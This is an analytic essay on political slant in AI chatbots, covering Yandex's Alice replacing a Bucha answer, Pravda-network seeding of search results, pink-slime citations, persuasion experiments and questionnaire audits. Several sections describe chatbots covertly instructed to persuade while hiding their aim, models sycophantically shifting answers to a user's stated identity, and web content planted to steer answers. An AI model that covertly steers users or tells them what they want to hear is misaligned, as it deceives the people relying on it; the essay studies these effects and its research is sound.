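A filter checks an answer after the model has written it, and can block or replace it. Outsiders seldom see one at work, but Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of the research project Policy Genome, recorded a likely case on video. He asked Alice, an assistant made by the Russian company Yandex, in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged. Alice began to show a correct answer, then replaced it with a refusal.

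In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) put seven questions about Russian war narratives to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Alice in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Two independent evaluators scored the 126 answers, according to Respublica.

| | English | Russian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | Refused 86% | Endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86%, refused none |
| DeepSeek | Accurate throughout | Endorsed Kremlin terms in 29% |

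Each language had seven questions, so 86% is six answers and 29% is two. One different answer would have moved DeepSeek's score by 14 points. Its two bad answers were still striking because it called Ukraine's Maidan revolution a "coup" and the invasion a "special military operation". Alice's result is harder to attribute to chance.

Alice's two columns probably have different causes. The video suggests that the underlying model could produce the truth about Bucha and that a filter removed it. But a filter that refuses questions can't explain the slant in the Russian answers, because Alice refused none of the Russian questions, so that slant must have come from the training, the system prompt or the sources. Res Publica's *Censored AI* reports that Alice's users were the first to get YandexGPT, the company's language model, but a test of the assistant can't show how much of the slant comes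 from the underlying model.

Samokhodskyi calls the overwriting "deliberate, real-time censorship", but his method page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, says the research does not aim to prove intent or infer causality. Companies install filters on purpose, but a crude filter that blocked everything about the war would have removed a false answer about Bucha as readily as a true one. The video also can't show whether Yandex acted on an official order. A consortium of Russian investors bought Yandex's Russian business in 2024, and Nilsson-Julien, in *Russia's war in Ukraine*, says that state censorship heavily influences it.

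The Russian state has more direct control over GigaChat, the chatbot of the majority state-owned bank Sberbank. Policy Genome did not test GigaChat, and Alice's scores can't substitute for its own. State ownership shows who could order a slant, but finding out whether there is one requires measuring GigaChat's answers.

The Western models answered 86% to 95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright, but Samokhodskyi found false balance in 5% to 19% of cases. Asked who provoked the conflict, Grok replied that this "depends on one's perspective". Samokhodskyi is right that an evaluator shouldn't present a documented invasion as a matter of opinion. But "provoked" is a looser word than "invaded", and the wording may have caused some of the hedging.

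### The Pravda network dispute

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so outsiders can influence their answers without altering the model. The Pravda network may be an attempt to do this on a large scale. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, it has about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, all recycled from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and similar sources. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, had told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. People who study the network call this tactic "grooming" language models.

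In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated false claims from a Moscow-based "news" network 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*).

A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a far lower figure. The researchers put each of 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported disinformation and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to back a false claim. The researchers blamed "data voids", topics on which good sources have published so little that a search turns up bad ones.

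Much of the difference comes from the questions. Alyukov and colleagues took five prompts from NewsGuard's report, wrote five that closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and wrote three about famous claims that major media had already debunked. Each prompt produced 32 answers, so the citation rates were:

| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
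| Five matching obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

An audit of the same chatbots on the same day would have reported a Pravda citation rate of 12.5% if it had asked only about obscure stories, and zero if it had asked only about famous claims. Both figures are correct, but they don't show how often chatbots cite Pravda in ordinary use. Calculating that rate requires knowing what people ask them.

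A larger study found the same sensitivity to wording and topic. In 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) put 300 questions about the war to four chatbots. Odessa Journal's *AI is advancing Russian propaganda narratives in Europe* reports that the answers cited Russian state-linked sources 18% of the time, with rates of just over 10% for neutral questions and about 25% for malicious ones. The Insider reports that the rate was 28.5% for questions about Ukrainian conscription and perceptions of NATO, but 10% or less for questions about war crimes and refugees.

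Topic alone can't explain the gap between 33% and 5%, however. Even if all 21 bad answers in the second study had come from NewsGuard's five prompts, the rate for those prompts would have been only 13%. NewsGuard tested more chatbots and also used prompts that imitate a propagandist asking for help. Alyukov and colleagues add that NewsGuard mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation, and that it did not release its full prompts or scoring rules.

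NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends leading and malicious prompts as a test of chatbots where the stakes are highest. It also says that a later replication will get different results because chatbots start to cite new debunks, some of which NewsGuard's own widely reported audit may have prompted. Both points are fair, but a malicious prompt measures how useful a chatbot is to a propagandist, which is weak evidence of what a curious voter will read. Greene and Shapiro's *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* faults earlier audits in general for using few questions, choosing them opaquely and neglecting the randomness of answers. Alyukov and colleagues used only thirteen prompts, although they repeated them to measure the randomness.

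The evidence for data voids also does less to rule out deliberate seeding than it first appears to. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations across all kinds of questions. But anyone planting a claim would do best to choose a subject nobody else had covered. They allow that somebody may create a void artificially, and Riddle, an online journal about Russia, sees no contradiction between the two sets of findings. The results from Alyukov and colleagues still give good reason to doubt that the network has changed what chatbots say about well-known events. The danger is greater with obscure claims, which readers are least able to check alone.

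### Later tests of state propaganda

In July 2026, the think tank Demos tested AI chatbots on some very obscure claims. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that its researchers took 50 narratives from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded in 2021 by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the leader of the Wagner mercenary group. One of the Foundation's stories was that Ukraine processed dead soldiers into meat products.

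The researchers questioned five companies' models in English, German and French. The models rejected or debunked the claim in 52% of answers, and in 16.6% they endorsed it, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9% they discussed the topic without revealing that the material came from a sanctioned organisation, so a reader would not have known from the answer to be careful.

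OpenAI objected that Demos had used GPT-4.1 Mini, a since-retired model that the company offered only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral said its raw model lacks the reasoning and context checks of its finished product. The results may therefore overstate the risk to ordinary chatbot users. They are more relevant to evaluators that other companies build, since a small firm making a fact-checker might well choose a cheap model and add few protections.

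Finished chatbots did better in the same month. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard asked six of them 30 questions based on 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true; NewsGuard left out malicious questions. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than a page of search results did.

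NPR scored the conclusion that each answer reached. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, looked at citations and reported that major AI platforms cite propaganda aligned with America's adversaries in most answers about international conflicts. Both results can be true, because an answer may cite a state outlet to contradict it. Such citations can still do harm. NPR found state-aligned sources more often in the answers where Claude failed than in those where it succeeded, though difficult questions could have caused both the poor sources and the failures.

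### Partisan sites posing as local news

Local elections regularly produce data voids because few good sources cover each race. American political groups fill some of these voids with "pink slime", partisan sites made to look like local newspapers. NewsGuard's analysts tested whether chatbots cite these sites and published the results in Politico Magazine on 25 September 2026 as *'Pink Slime' Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms*.

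According to the summary in Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 81 of 168 answers from seven chatbots (48.2%) cited at least one partisan news site. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. ChatGPT cited partisan sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. In 7.7% of all answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text itself.

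The prompts involved twelve known sites, six on the left and six on the right, so the 48.2% is not a rate for election questions in general. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, because it sells a browser extension that shows its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Neither point does much to excuse the missing labels, because the chatbots could have found out online who was behind the sites. In August a local paper, the Juneau Independent, had reported that American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind The Alaska Navigator.

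Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. A chatbot with no built-in bias can therefore favour whichever side publishes more. The website is then the disguised advocate, and the company that runs the chatbot may be deceived along with the reader.

NPR found a more extreme example a month later. It asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, and ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, citing the Kalamazoo Beacon. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), all 16 of the Beacon's stories were about McCann. ChatGPT cited the Beacon's network in 19 answers, about half of those in the test. NPR could not find out who ran it.

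Operators have some control over this. Huo (2026) says in the original NPR report, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools both repeated false accusations from a fake video about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, and links the video to Russia.

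One person can have a similar effect. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes The Washington Post's tests of the Ballot Brief, a voter guide that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the election. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established guides from nonprofits, but by the Post's second round of tests it was also frequently linking to the Ballot Brief, so an auditor who stopped after the first round would have missed the change.

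## Can people notice a slanted evaluator by reading its answers?

A reader can notice that an evaluator is slanted and still be influenced by it, so experimenters have to measure noticing and persuasion separately.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made it liberal, conservative or neutral, and participants knew only that they would be using AI. In one task, participants asked it about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. In the other, they played a mayor dividing spare money among four services and asked the chatbot for advice.

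Opinions mostly moved towards the chatbot's side, even among people from the opposite party. On topics that conservatives usually support, the conservative chatbot multiplied Democrats' odds of a more conservative shift by 2.7 compared with the neutral one (regression coefficient 0.98, and e^0.98 ≈ 2.7). On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot multiplied those odds by about four for both parties. The liberal chatbot had no measurable effect on these topics beyond that of the neutral one, perhaps because the neutral one had already moved people the same way.

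The budgets moved too. These are the average changes, in percentage points of the money available, among people whose chatbot opposed their party:

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Among people who used a slanted chatbot, 54% said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. The analysis did not account for people who wrongly called the neutral chatbot biased, so it is unclear how much better than guessing these users did.

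Fisher and colleagues found that noticing the bias had no significant effect, and concluded that recognising it did not reduce its influence. The evidence for this conclusion is weak. They warn that the sample may have been too small, and people who notice bias may differ from those who don't. Their regression also used a single term for noticing, for both liberal and conservative chatbots. If noticing had weakened both the liberal and the conservative shifts, the two effects would have had opposite signs and could have cancelled out.

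### When people know which way a fact-checker leans

He, Horne and Nevo (2026) ran a better test in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent…*. They built two AI fact-checkers, one with liberal instructions and mostly left-leaning sources, the other with conservative instructions and mostly right-leaning sources. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed the headlines with a bot and rated them again. The interface listed typical outlets in advance and marked citations with blue or red badges, and most participants correctly perceived which way the bot leaned.

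Participants' trust in headlines still followed the bot's verdicts. In the first experiment, trust in a true headline rose by 0.93 points when the bot called it true and fell by 0.96 when the bot wrongly called it false. Trust in a false headline rose by 0.45 when the bot called it true. How far participants thought the bot's politics were from their own made no measurable difference for false headlines and only a small one for true headlines. The bots were right about 80% to 91% of the time, so trusting them was usually sensible, but participants were not good at spotting the bots' mistakes.

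### Comparing answers side by side

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall made slant easier to see by showing people anonymous answers in pairs. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings by 10,007 Americans, covering 24 models and 30 political topics. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. Raters perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they could not, on average, distinguish from neutral.

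In a later run, Grok ranked as the most left-leaning model. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models. People can therefore notice slant that favours their own side, at least on average and when they have another answer for comparison, though someone using a chatbot at home normally sees only one.

These ratings also measure perceptions. Fisher and colleagues knew which chatbots were slanted because they had introduced the slant themselves, but nobody knows the true slant of a commercial model's answer on the death penalty. Hall accepts that an answer people consider neutral may be factually wrong.

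### Slant in everyday use

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 registered voters who used a specially built chatbot for twelve weeks. In the last eight weeks, one version of the chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation.

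Users of the slanted version rated it 0.12 standard deviations more biased than users of the ordinary version rated theirs. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random user of the slanted version would have given a higher bias rating than a random user of the ordinary version about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. For a chatbot that argued openly in a single conversation, the difference was 1.28 standard deviations, or about 82% by the same calculation.

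The stealthy chatbot moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open one. It had few chances to persuade, since it raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations and never raised it with 40% of its users. An AI fact-checker would have far more chances, because people bring disputed claims to it.

A smaller test within the same project is closer to that situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to be positive about it or to give a balanced view. The positive version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

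### Does it help to label an advocate?

Open advocates can persuade people too. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a leading candidate in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American conversations moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*.

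An experimenter could measure the effect of the disguise by giving all participants the same slanted evaluator, telling half that it is an advocate and half that it is neutral. Nobody appears to have done exactly this, but several experiments from 2026 come close.

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved their attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent label saying that it was AI. When a card also quoted its instructions to persuade people and hide that aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Even the unlabelled version wasn't posing as neutral, because everyone knew that the chatbot came from a campaign. A chatbot that did pose as neutral might shift attitudes more.

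A general warning can work almost as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of 3,208 American participants that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may select evidence. This warning cut the change in their attitudes by about 46%. Telling them which side the chatbot would argue added no significant protection. In both experiments, people learned about the persuasion before the conversation began, which may help more than becoming suspicious halfway through.

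Labels had less effect in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an ebook using either a search engine or a chatbot that promoted randomly chosen "sponsored" titles. With the chatbot, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% with ordinary search placement. A "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the chatbot's effect. When the chatbot was told to hide its intent, participants detected the steering less than 10% of the time. People may care less about being steered towards a book than towards a policy.

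Suspicion can also protect false beliefs. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT talked with 2,144 Americans who held a misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. It argued for the consensus among economists. Telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. A disguised advocate could exploit this by accusing honest evaluators of bias, much as GFCN accuses Western fact-checkers.

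### Why one answer reveals little

In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, an answer from an Alibaba model supported abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and raters saw it as left-leaning. But a short answer has to leave something out, and its writer could defend each omission by saying there was no room.

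Caveats are just as easy to defend. One of Fisher's Republican participants told the conservative chatbot that they would probably support multifamily zoning because it would help people who couldn't afford to buy a home. The chatbot agreed that it could help, then brought up overcrowding, traffic and falling property values. When the participant said that it depended on the location and the rent, the chatbot replied that even expensive buildings cause traffic. The participant thanked it for "great points" and went from agreeing with the policy to strongly disagreeing.

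Real opponents of multifamily zoning make all of these objections, and an impartial assistant might raise them to test someone's reasoning. A reader would have to see whether the chatbot pressed those opponents equally hard to tell whether it was impartial. Selective emphasis, one-sided caveats and omissions can be forms of covert political bias, in which a model treats matching topics unequally without stating a position.

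Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, provide figures that show how little one reply reveals. They made six models pick a side on 220 contested questions, then asked for help with the same questions in fresh chats while posing as users who leaned one way or the other. When the user leaned against the model's choice, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly. When the user agreed with the model, 16% still did. If a user thinks it equally likely that a model agrees or disagrees with them, one such reply should raise the probability of disagreement to:

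0.46 / (0.46 + 0.16) ≈ 74%.

That leaves about one chance in four that the model was criticising a position it would have picked itself.

### Three common pieces of advice

Asking a model whether it is biased works best when the operator has been careless. In February 2025, for example, users got Grok to reveal the instruction that protected Musk and Trump. But an operator can tell a model to conceal its purpose, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did, and models often don't disclose their leanings even without such an instruction. Pradhan and colleagues found that 85% of the replies criticising the user's position did not mention that the model had a view of its own. Muse Glimmer never stated its own view in 282 replies about public policy, although it took a strong position on 73% of those questions when it had to choose. Asking a model to choose between two positions is therefore more useful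 than asking about bias, though a model told to hide its side could fake the choice too.

Looking for loaded words is not much better. Fisher and colleagues checked the budget conversations for 23 persuasion techniques, including loaded language, and found no significant difference between the slanted and neutral chatbots. But the chatbots did emphasise different considerations. For example, the conservative one talked more about security. Readers should therefore pay more attention to missing considerations than to tone.

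A calm tone may hide slant. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) suggests that some participants were less likely to notice that a chatbot disagreed with them because it was respectful. Harrison reports that answers people saw as neutral more often contained words such as "balance" and "complex", which a disguised advocate could easily add.

Checking citations catches false quotations, such as GFCN's figures from the Eurobarometer, but it's less useful against selective sourcing. He and colleagues instructed their bots to cite at least three sources from one political camp, and the bots nearly always did. A reader could have opened every link, found that it supported the answer and still not known what the other camp's outlets had reported. It helps to look at the whole list and find out who publishes each source.

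### A routine for users

This routine takes perhaps half an hour.

1. Choose three or four disputed questions. Avoid claims that you can already judge, because a disguised advocate will probably get those right. Write down the main facts that each side would want in an answer.
2. For a question of values, open two new chats with the memory feature switched off. Say in one that you lean towards side A, and in the other that you lean towards side B.
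3. For a factual claim, leave your own views out and change only the party of the person who made it.
4. Compare the answers with your notes, and look up who publishes the sources.
5. Ask an evaluator from another company the same questions. Show the answers to somebody who disagrees with you.

You can use Pradhan and colleagues' scoring method for the second step, scoring each answer from +4 (strongly for A) to −4 (strongly for B). Suppose the evaluator scores +3 when you lean towards A and +1 when you lean towards B. The average, +2, measures how far it favours A whichever way you lean, and half the difference, 1, measures how far it follows you. Scores of +3 and −3 would average zero and suggest sycophancy. Answers also vary by chance, so it helps to repeat any pair that looks suspicious.

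The fifth step is worthwhile because an impartial answer doesn't have to annoy one side. Stray (2026) collected 208,152 ratings from 7,434 people for *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* and found that AI answers could get high approval from both sides on all 20 issues tested.

The routine would miss a slant that affects only subjects the user didn't ask about, such as one candidate in one local race. It would also miss a fact that both evaluators left out and neither reader knew. Comparing different companies' models helps less when the models lean the same way, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's raters thought most of them did. If the evaluator treats the two parties differently, the routine can't show whether anyone intended it to.

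## What do political questionnaires reveal about an AI model?

Auditors usually measure a model's politics with a questionnaire, which covers far more subjects than a user could compare alone. They ask the model a fixed list of questions, score each answer and combine the scores to place the model on a political scale. This is a black-box audit, so anyone who can question a model can run one.

### How auditors turn answers into a score

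The most popular questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, a free online quiz from 2001. It has 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers produce an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian, each from −10 to +10. The quiz's owners keep the formula secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Navigating the digital spectrum* by submitting 372 sets of random answers and recording the scores. Eighteen statements affect the economic score and 43 affect the social score. The remaining statement, about predatory multinationals, affects neither.

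Two other instruments come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Its Political Typology quiz sorts people into groups such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Its American Trends Panel surveys are more useful to auditors because Pew has recorded how thousands of Democrats and Republicans answered each question.

Auditors use the Wasserstein distance to compare a model with those two groups. If each set of answers is a row of piles of earth, one for each option in order, the distance is the least work needed to turn one row into the other. Work is the amount of earth moved times the number of steps it travels. Dividing the distance by its largest possible value gives a number between 0 and 1. Here is an invented example.

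| | Strongly favour | Somewhat favour | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Republicans | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Model | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

To turn the model's single pile into the Democrats' piles, 50% of it must move one step to the left, 15% one step to the right and 5% two steps to the right. That is 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.75 steps, and dividing by the maximum of three gives 0.25. The same calculation for the Republicans gives 0.40, so the model is closer to the Democrats on this question. Auditors then calculate the share of questions on which the model is closer to the Democrats.

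The first audits of chatbots appeared in 2023. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) recounts that, soon after ChatGPT's release, Hartmann and colleagues found that its answers to German and Dutch voting advice quizzes matched the programmes of socialist and green parties. In 2024 Rozado found that models leaned in the same direction on many questionnaires, which *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites as a reason to trust the Political Compass. But Röttger and colleagues reported that year that models' answers could flip when the test forced them to choose between fixed options, and change again when the wording changed slightly. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) cites this as evidence that the test is unstable when models take it. The models in these early studies are long obsolete, but auditors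 still disagree about whether such scores reflect a model's political leanings or the design of the test.

### Changing who asks

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) suspected that the scores also depend on who is asking. In April 2026 they gave all three instruments to six models and collected 30,990 answers. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

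When the questions included no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. Their answers were closer to the Democrats' on 57% to 63% of 1,540 Pew survey questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 most divisive ones. A habit of agreeing with everything can't explain the left-wing scores on the Political Compass. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 statements on which agreement is right-wing and 20 on which it is left-wing, so a model that always agreed would have scored as right-wing.

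They then took the 500 Pew questions that divided the parties most and added one sentence before each: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In other runs, the sentence described the asker as a progressive Democrat or a university researcher auditing AI. The questions and answer options stayed the same.

| Asker | Share of answers closer to Democrats', lowest to highest model |
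| --- | --- |
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| University researcher | Within 5 points of the model's own share above |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative's sentence cut the Democratic share by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models then sided with Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass, five of the six crossed from left to right, while GPT-4o stayed slightly left of center. The average movement to the right, measured by Wasserstein distance, was eight times larger than the movement to the left.

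Törnberg and Schimmel's explanation is that models take a bare survey question to come from a left-leaning asker. To test this, they took the 30 most divisive questions and had each model say which option the asker wanted to hear before giving its own answer. The models named the Democratic option 75% of the time when no identity was stated, 87% when the asker was progressive and 19% when the asker was conservative. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the unnamed asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. They conclude that audits partly measure sycophancy towards the auditor.

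Törnberg and Schimmel's own follow-up tests weaken this explanation. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the unnamed asker averaged 3.9, almost in the middle. A model that describes a near-centrist who wants Democratic answers may be attributing its own preferred answer to the asker. They also tried introducing the asker as a retiree filling in a postal survey or as an "ordinary American". Both moved the answers to the right only about 7% as far as introducing the asker as a conservative Republican did. If the lean came mostly from pleasing an academic, replacing the academic with a retiree should have removed much more of it.

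The study therefore supports a real left lean under ordinary test conditions, which Törnberg and Schimmel accept. They acknowledge that they can't show whether the lean would disappear under a truly neutral prompt, because any wording may suggest some kind of asker. Their stronger finding is that the usual score is a poor predictor of what a model will tell a user who says she is a conservative.

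However, a model could read the sentence they used, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel think this probably accounts for some of the effect. To avoid this ambiguity, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, put the description of the user in a separate block of background information when they asked 13 models to comment on short news reports. Some models shifted more in response to the user's identity and others in response to an opinion the user expressed, and a model's sensitivity to one did not necessarily predict its sensitivity to the other. An auditor who varied only the user's party could therefore miss a model that mainly follows the user's opinions.

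### Is the asymmetry a ceiling effect?

Törnberg and Schimmel interpret the eightfold asymmetry as a sign that the models had assumed from the start that the person asking leaned left, so their answers changed little when that person was openly progressive. But a model that gave Democratic answers for any other reason would also have had little room to move further left.

Relative to the room they had, the models moved about equally far in both directions, judging roughly from the midpoints of the ranges in the table. The progressive asker raised the Democratic share from about 73.5% to 89%, which is 58% of the 26.5 points between the starting share and 100%. The conservative asker lowered it to about 28.5%, a drop of 45 points, or 61% of the distance to zero.

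The Wasserstein distance exaggerates the difference because each model picked a single option per question, while real Democrats' answers are spread over several. In the invented example, the model's distance from the Democrats is at least 0.25 whichever option it picks. If a progressive asker moved the model from "somewhat favour" to "strongly favour", the distance would still be 0.25, so the study's measure of leftward movement would be zero.

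Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models that leaned furthest left at the start moved furthest right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80). They treat this as further evidence because they would expect a model with a fixed ideology to resist. Six models are too few to settle this, since unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong about 6% of the time. They also acknowledge that a ceiling effect would produce the same pattern. The asymmetry is therefore poor evidence about whom the models took the auditor to be. The fall of 28 to 62 points is much better evidence of sensitivity to the asker, because a ceiling effect could not have produced it.

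### Changing the wording, the language and the test

Small changes to a questionnaire can change the score even if the asker stays the same. Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass to eight open-weight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They sampled 300 configurations in 14 languages, varying the instructions, the order and labels of the options, and several other features. Most models leaned libertarian-left on average. Changing the language often shifted a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

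It is hard to tell whether such shifts come from the model. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the official translations of the Political Compass may not be equivalent, so a model could score differently in French because the French statements are milder or harsher.

The order of the answer options can make a model appear to have a political position when it has none. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model that always picked the first option would score zero on economics and +4.36 on the social scale, which is clearly authoritarian. They reversed the options and labels and averaged the results to cancel this effect. After the correction, a model that picks by position or at random scores at the centre.

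A score near the centre can mean that the model's answers don't depend on the statements at all. The smallest Gemma model chose left-leaning answers about half the time, as random answering would produce. An auditor who saw only its coordinates might have called it the most neutral of the eight models.

Debevc and colleagues also told the models to answer as centrists. Without this instruction, the largest Gemma model answered "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" to 61% of the economic statements, and 71% of its economic answers pointed left. With it, strong answers fell to 21%, but 64% of answers still pointed left. The share of social answers pointing in the libertarian direction hardly changed. An operator could use the same instruction to make a slanted evaluator sound more moderate while most of its answers kept their direction.

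The choice of questionnaire also matters. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the 75 policy questions of Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice tool, and also asked how they would vote in real Swiss referendums. The models leaned left on the policy questions but voted most like the centrist parties in the referendums. Two models voted no in 83% to 94% of the referendums, rejecting progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A left-right scale would misrepresent this bias against change.

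In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) used real parliamentary motions instead of a questionnaire. They had models vote for or against 2,701 Dutch motions, 10,584 Norwegian ones and 2,480 Spanish ones, and removed the introductions because these often contain persuasive language. They learned how votes relate to political positions by comparing each party's votes with where political scientists placed it on economic and social scales. They then used the models' votes to place the models on the same scales.

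The models were mostly centre-left, closest to parties such as Spain's PSOE and far from the right-wing parties. On social questions in the Netherlands, they were nearer to the Christian democrats than to the progressive parties. Using thousands of motions reduces the influence of any one question, and including every motion from a period prevents an auditor from picking convenient ones. But Chen and colleagues tested mostly small or old models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Some may have voted haphazardly, which could also have moved them towards the middle of the map.

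### The Washington Post test

Multiple-choice answers don't represent well the prose that people read, so in the Washington Post test of June 2026, Schaul asked six models to write short answers. He classified these by hand as left-leaning, right-leaning or both. He asked each question five times, and an AI model that sorted the repeated answers agreed with him in 98% of cases. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the results by version.

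| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Schaul limited answers to 30 words. Anthropic objected that most people don't use its products this way and that Claude usually has more room for context. This is a fair point about everyday use, but the limit did not force models to be one-sided, since Gemini fitted both sides into 93% of its answers. The test shows which side a model leaves out when space is short.

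Presenting both sides isn't always impartial. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer territory for its resources. An evaluator that invents a case for every position would do well on this test even though it would be bad at judging which claims are true.

Grok had the second-lowest share of purely left-leaning answers overall, but on trans rights it gave only right-leaning arguments, which matched Elon Musk's public position. Only a topic-by-topic comparison could have revealed this exception. The Decoder takes it as a sign that somebody deliberately adjusted the model on certain topics. That is possible, but agreement with Musk on one subject is weak evidence, especially as xAI had already described an earlier match with his views as unintended.

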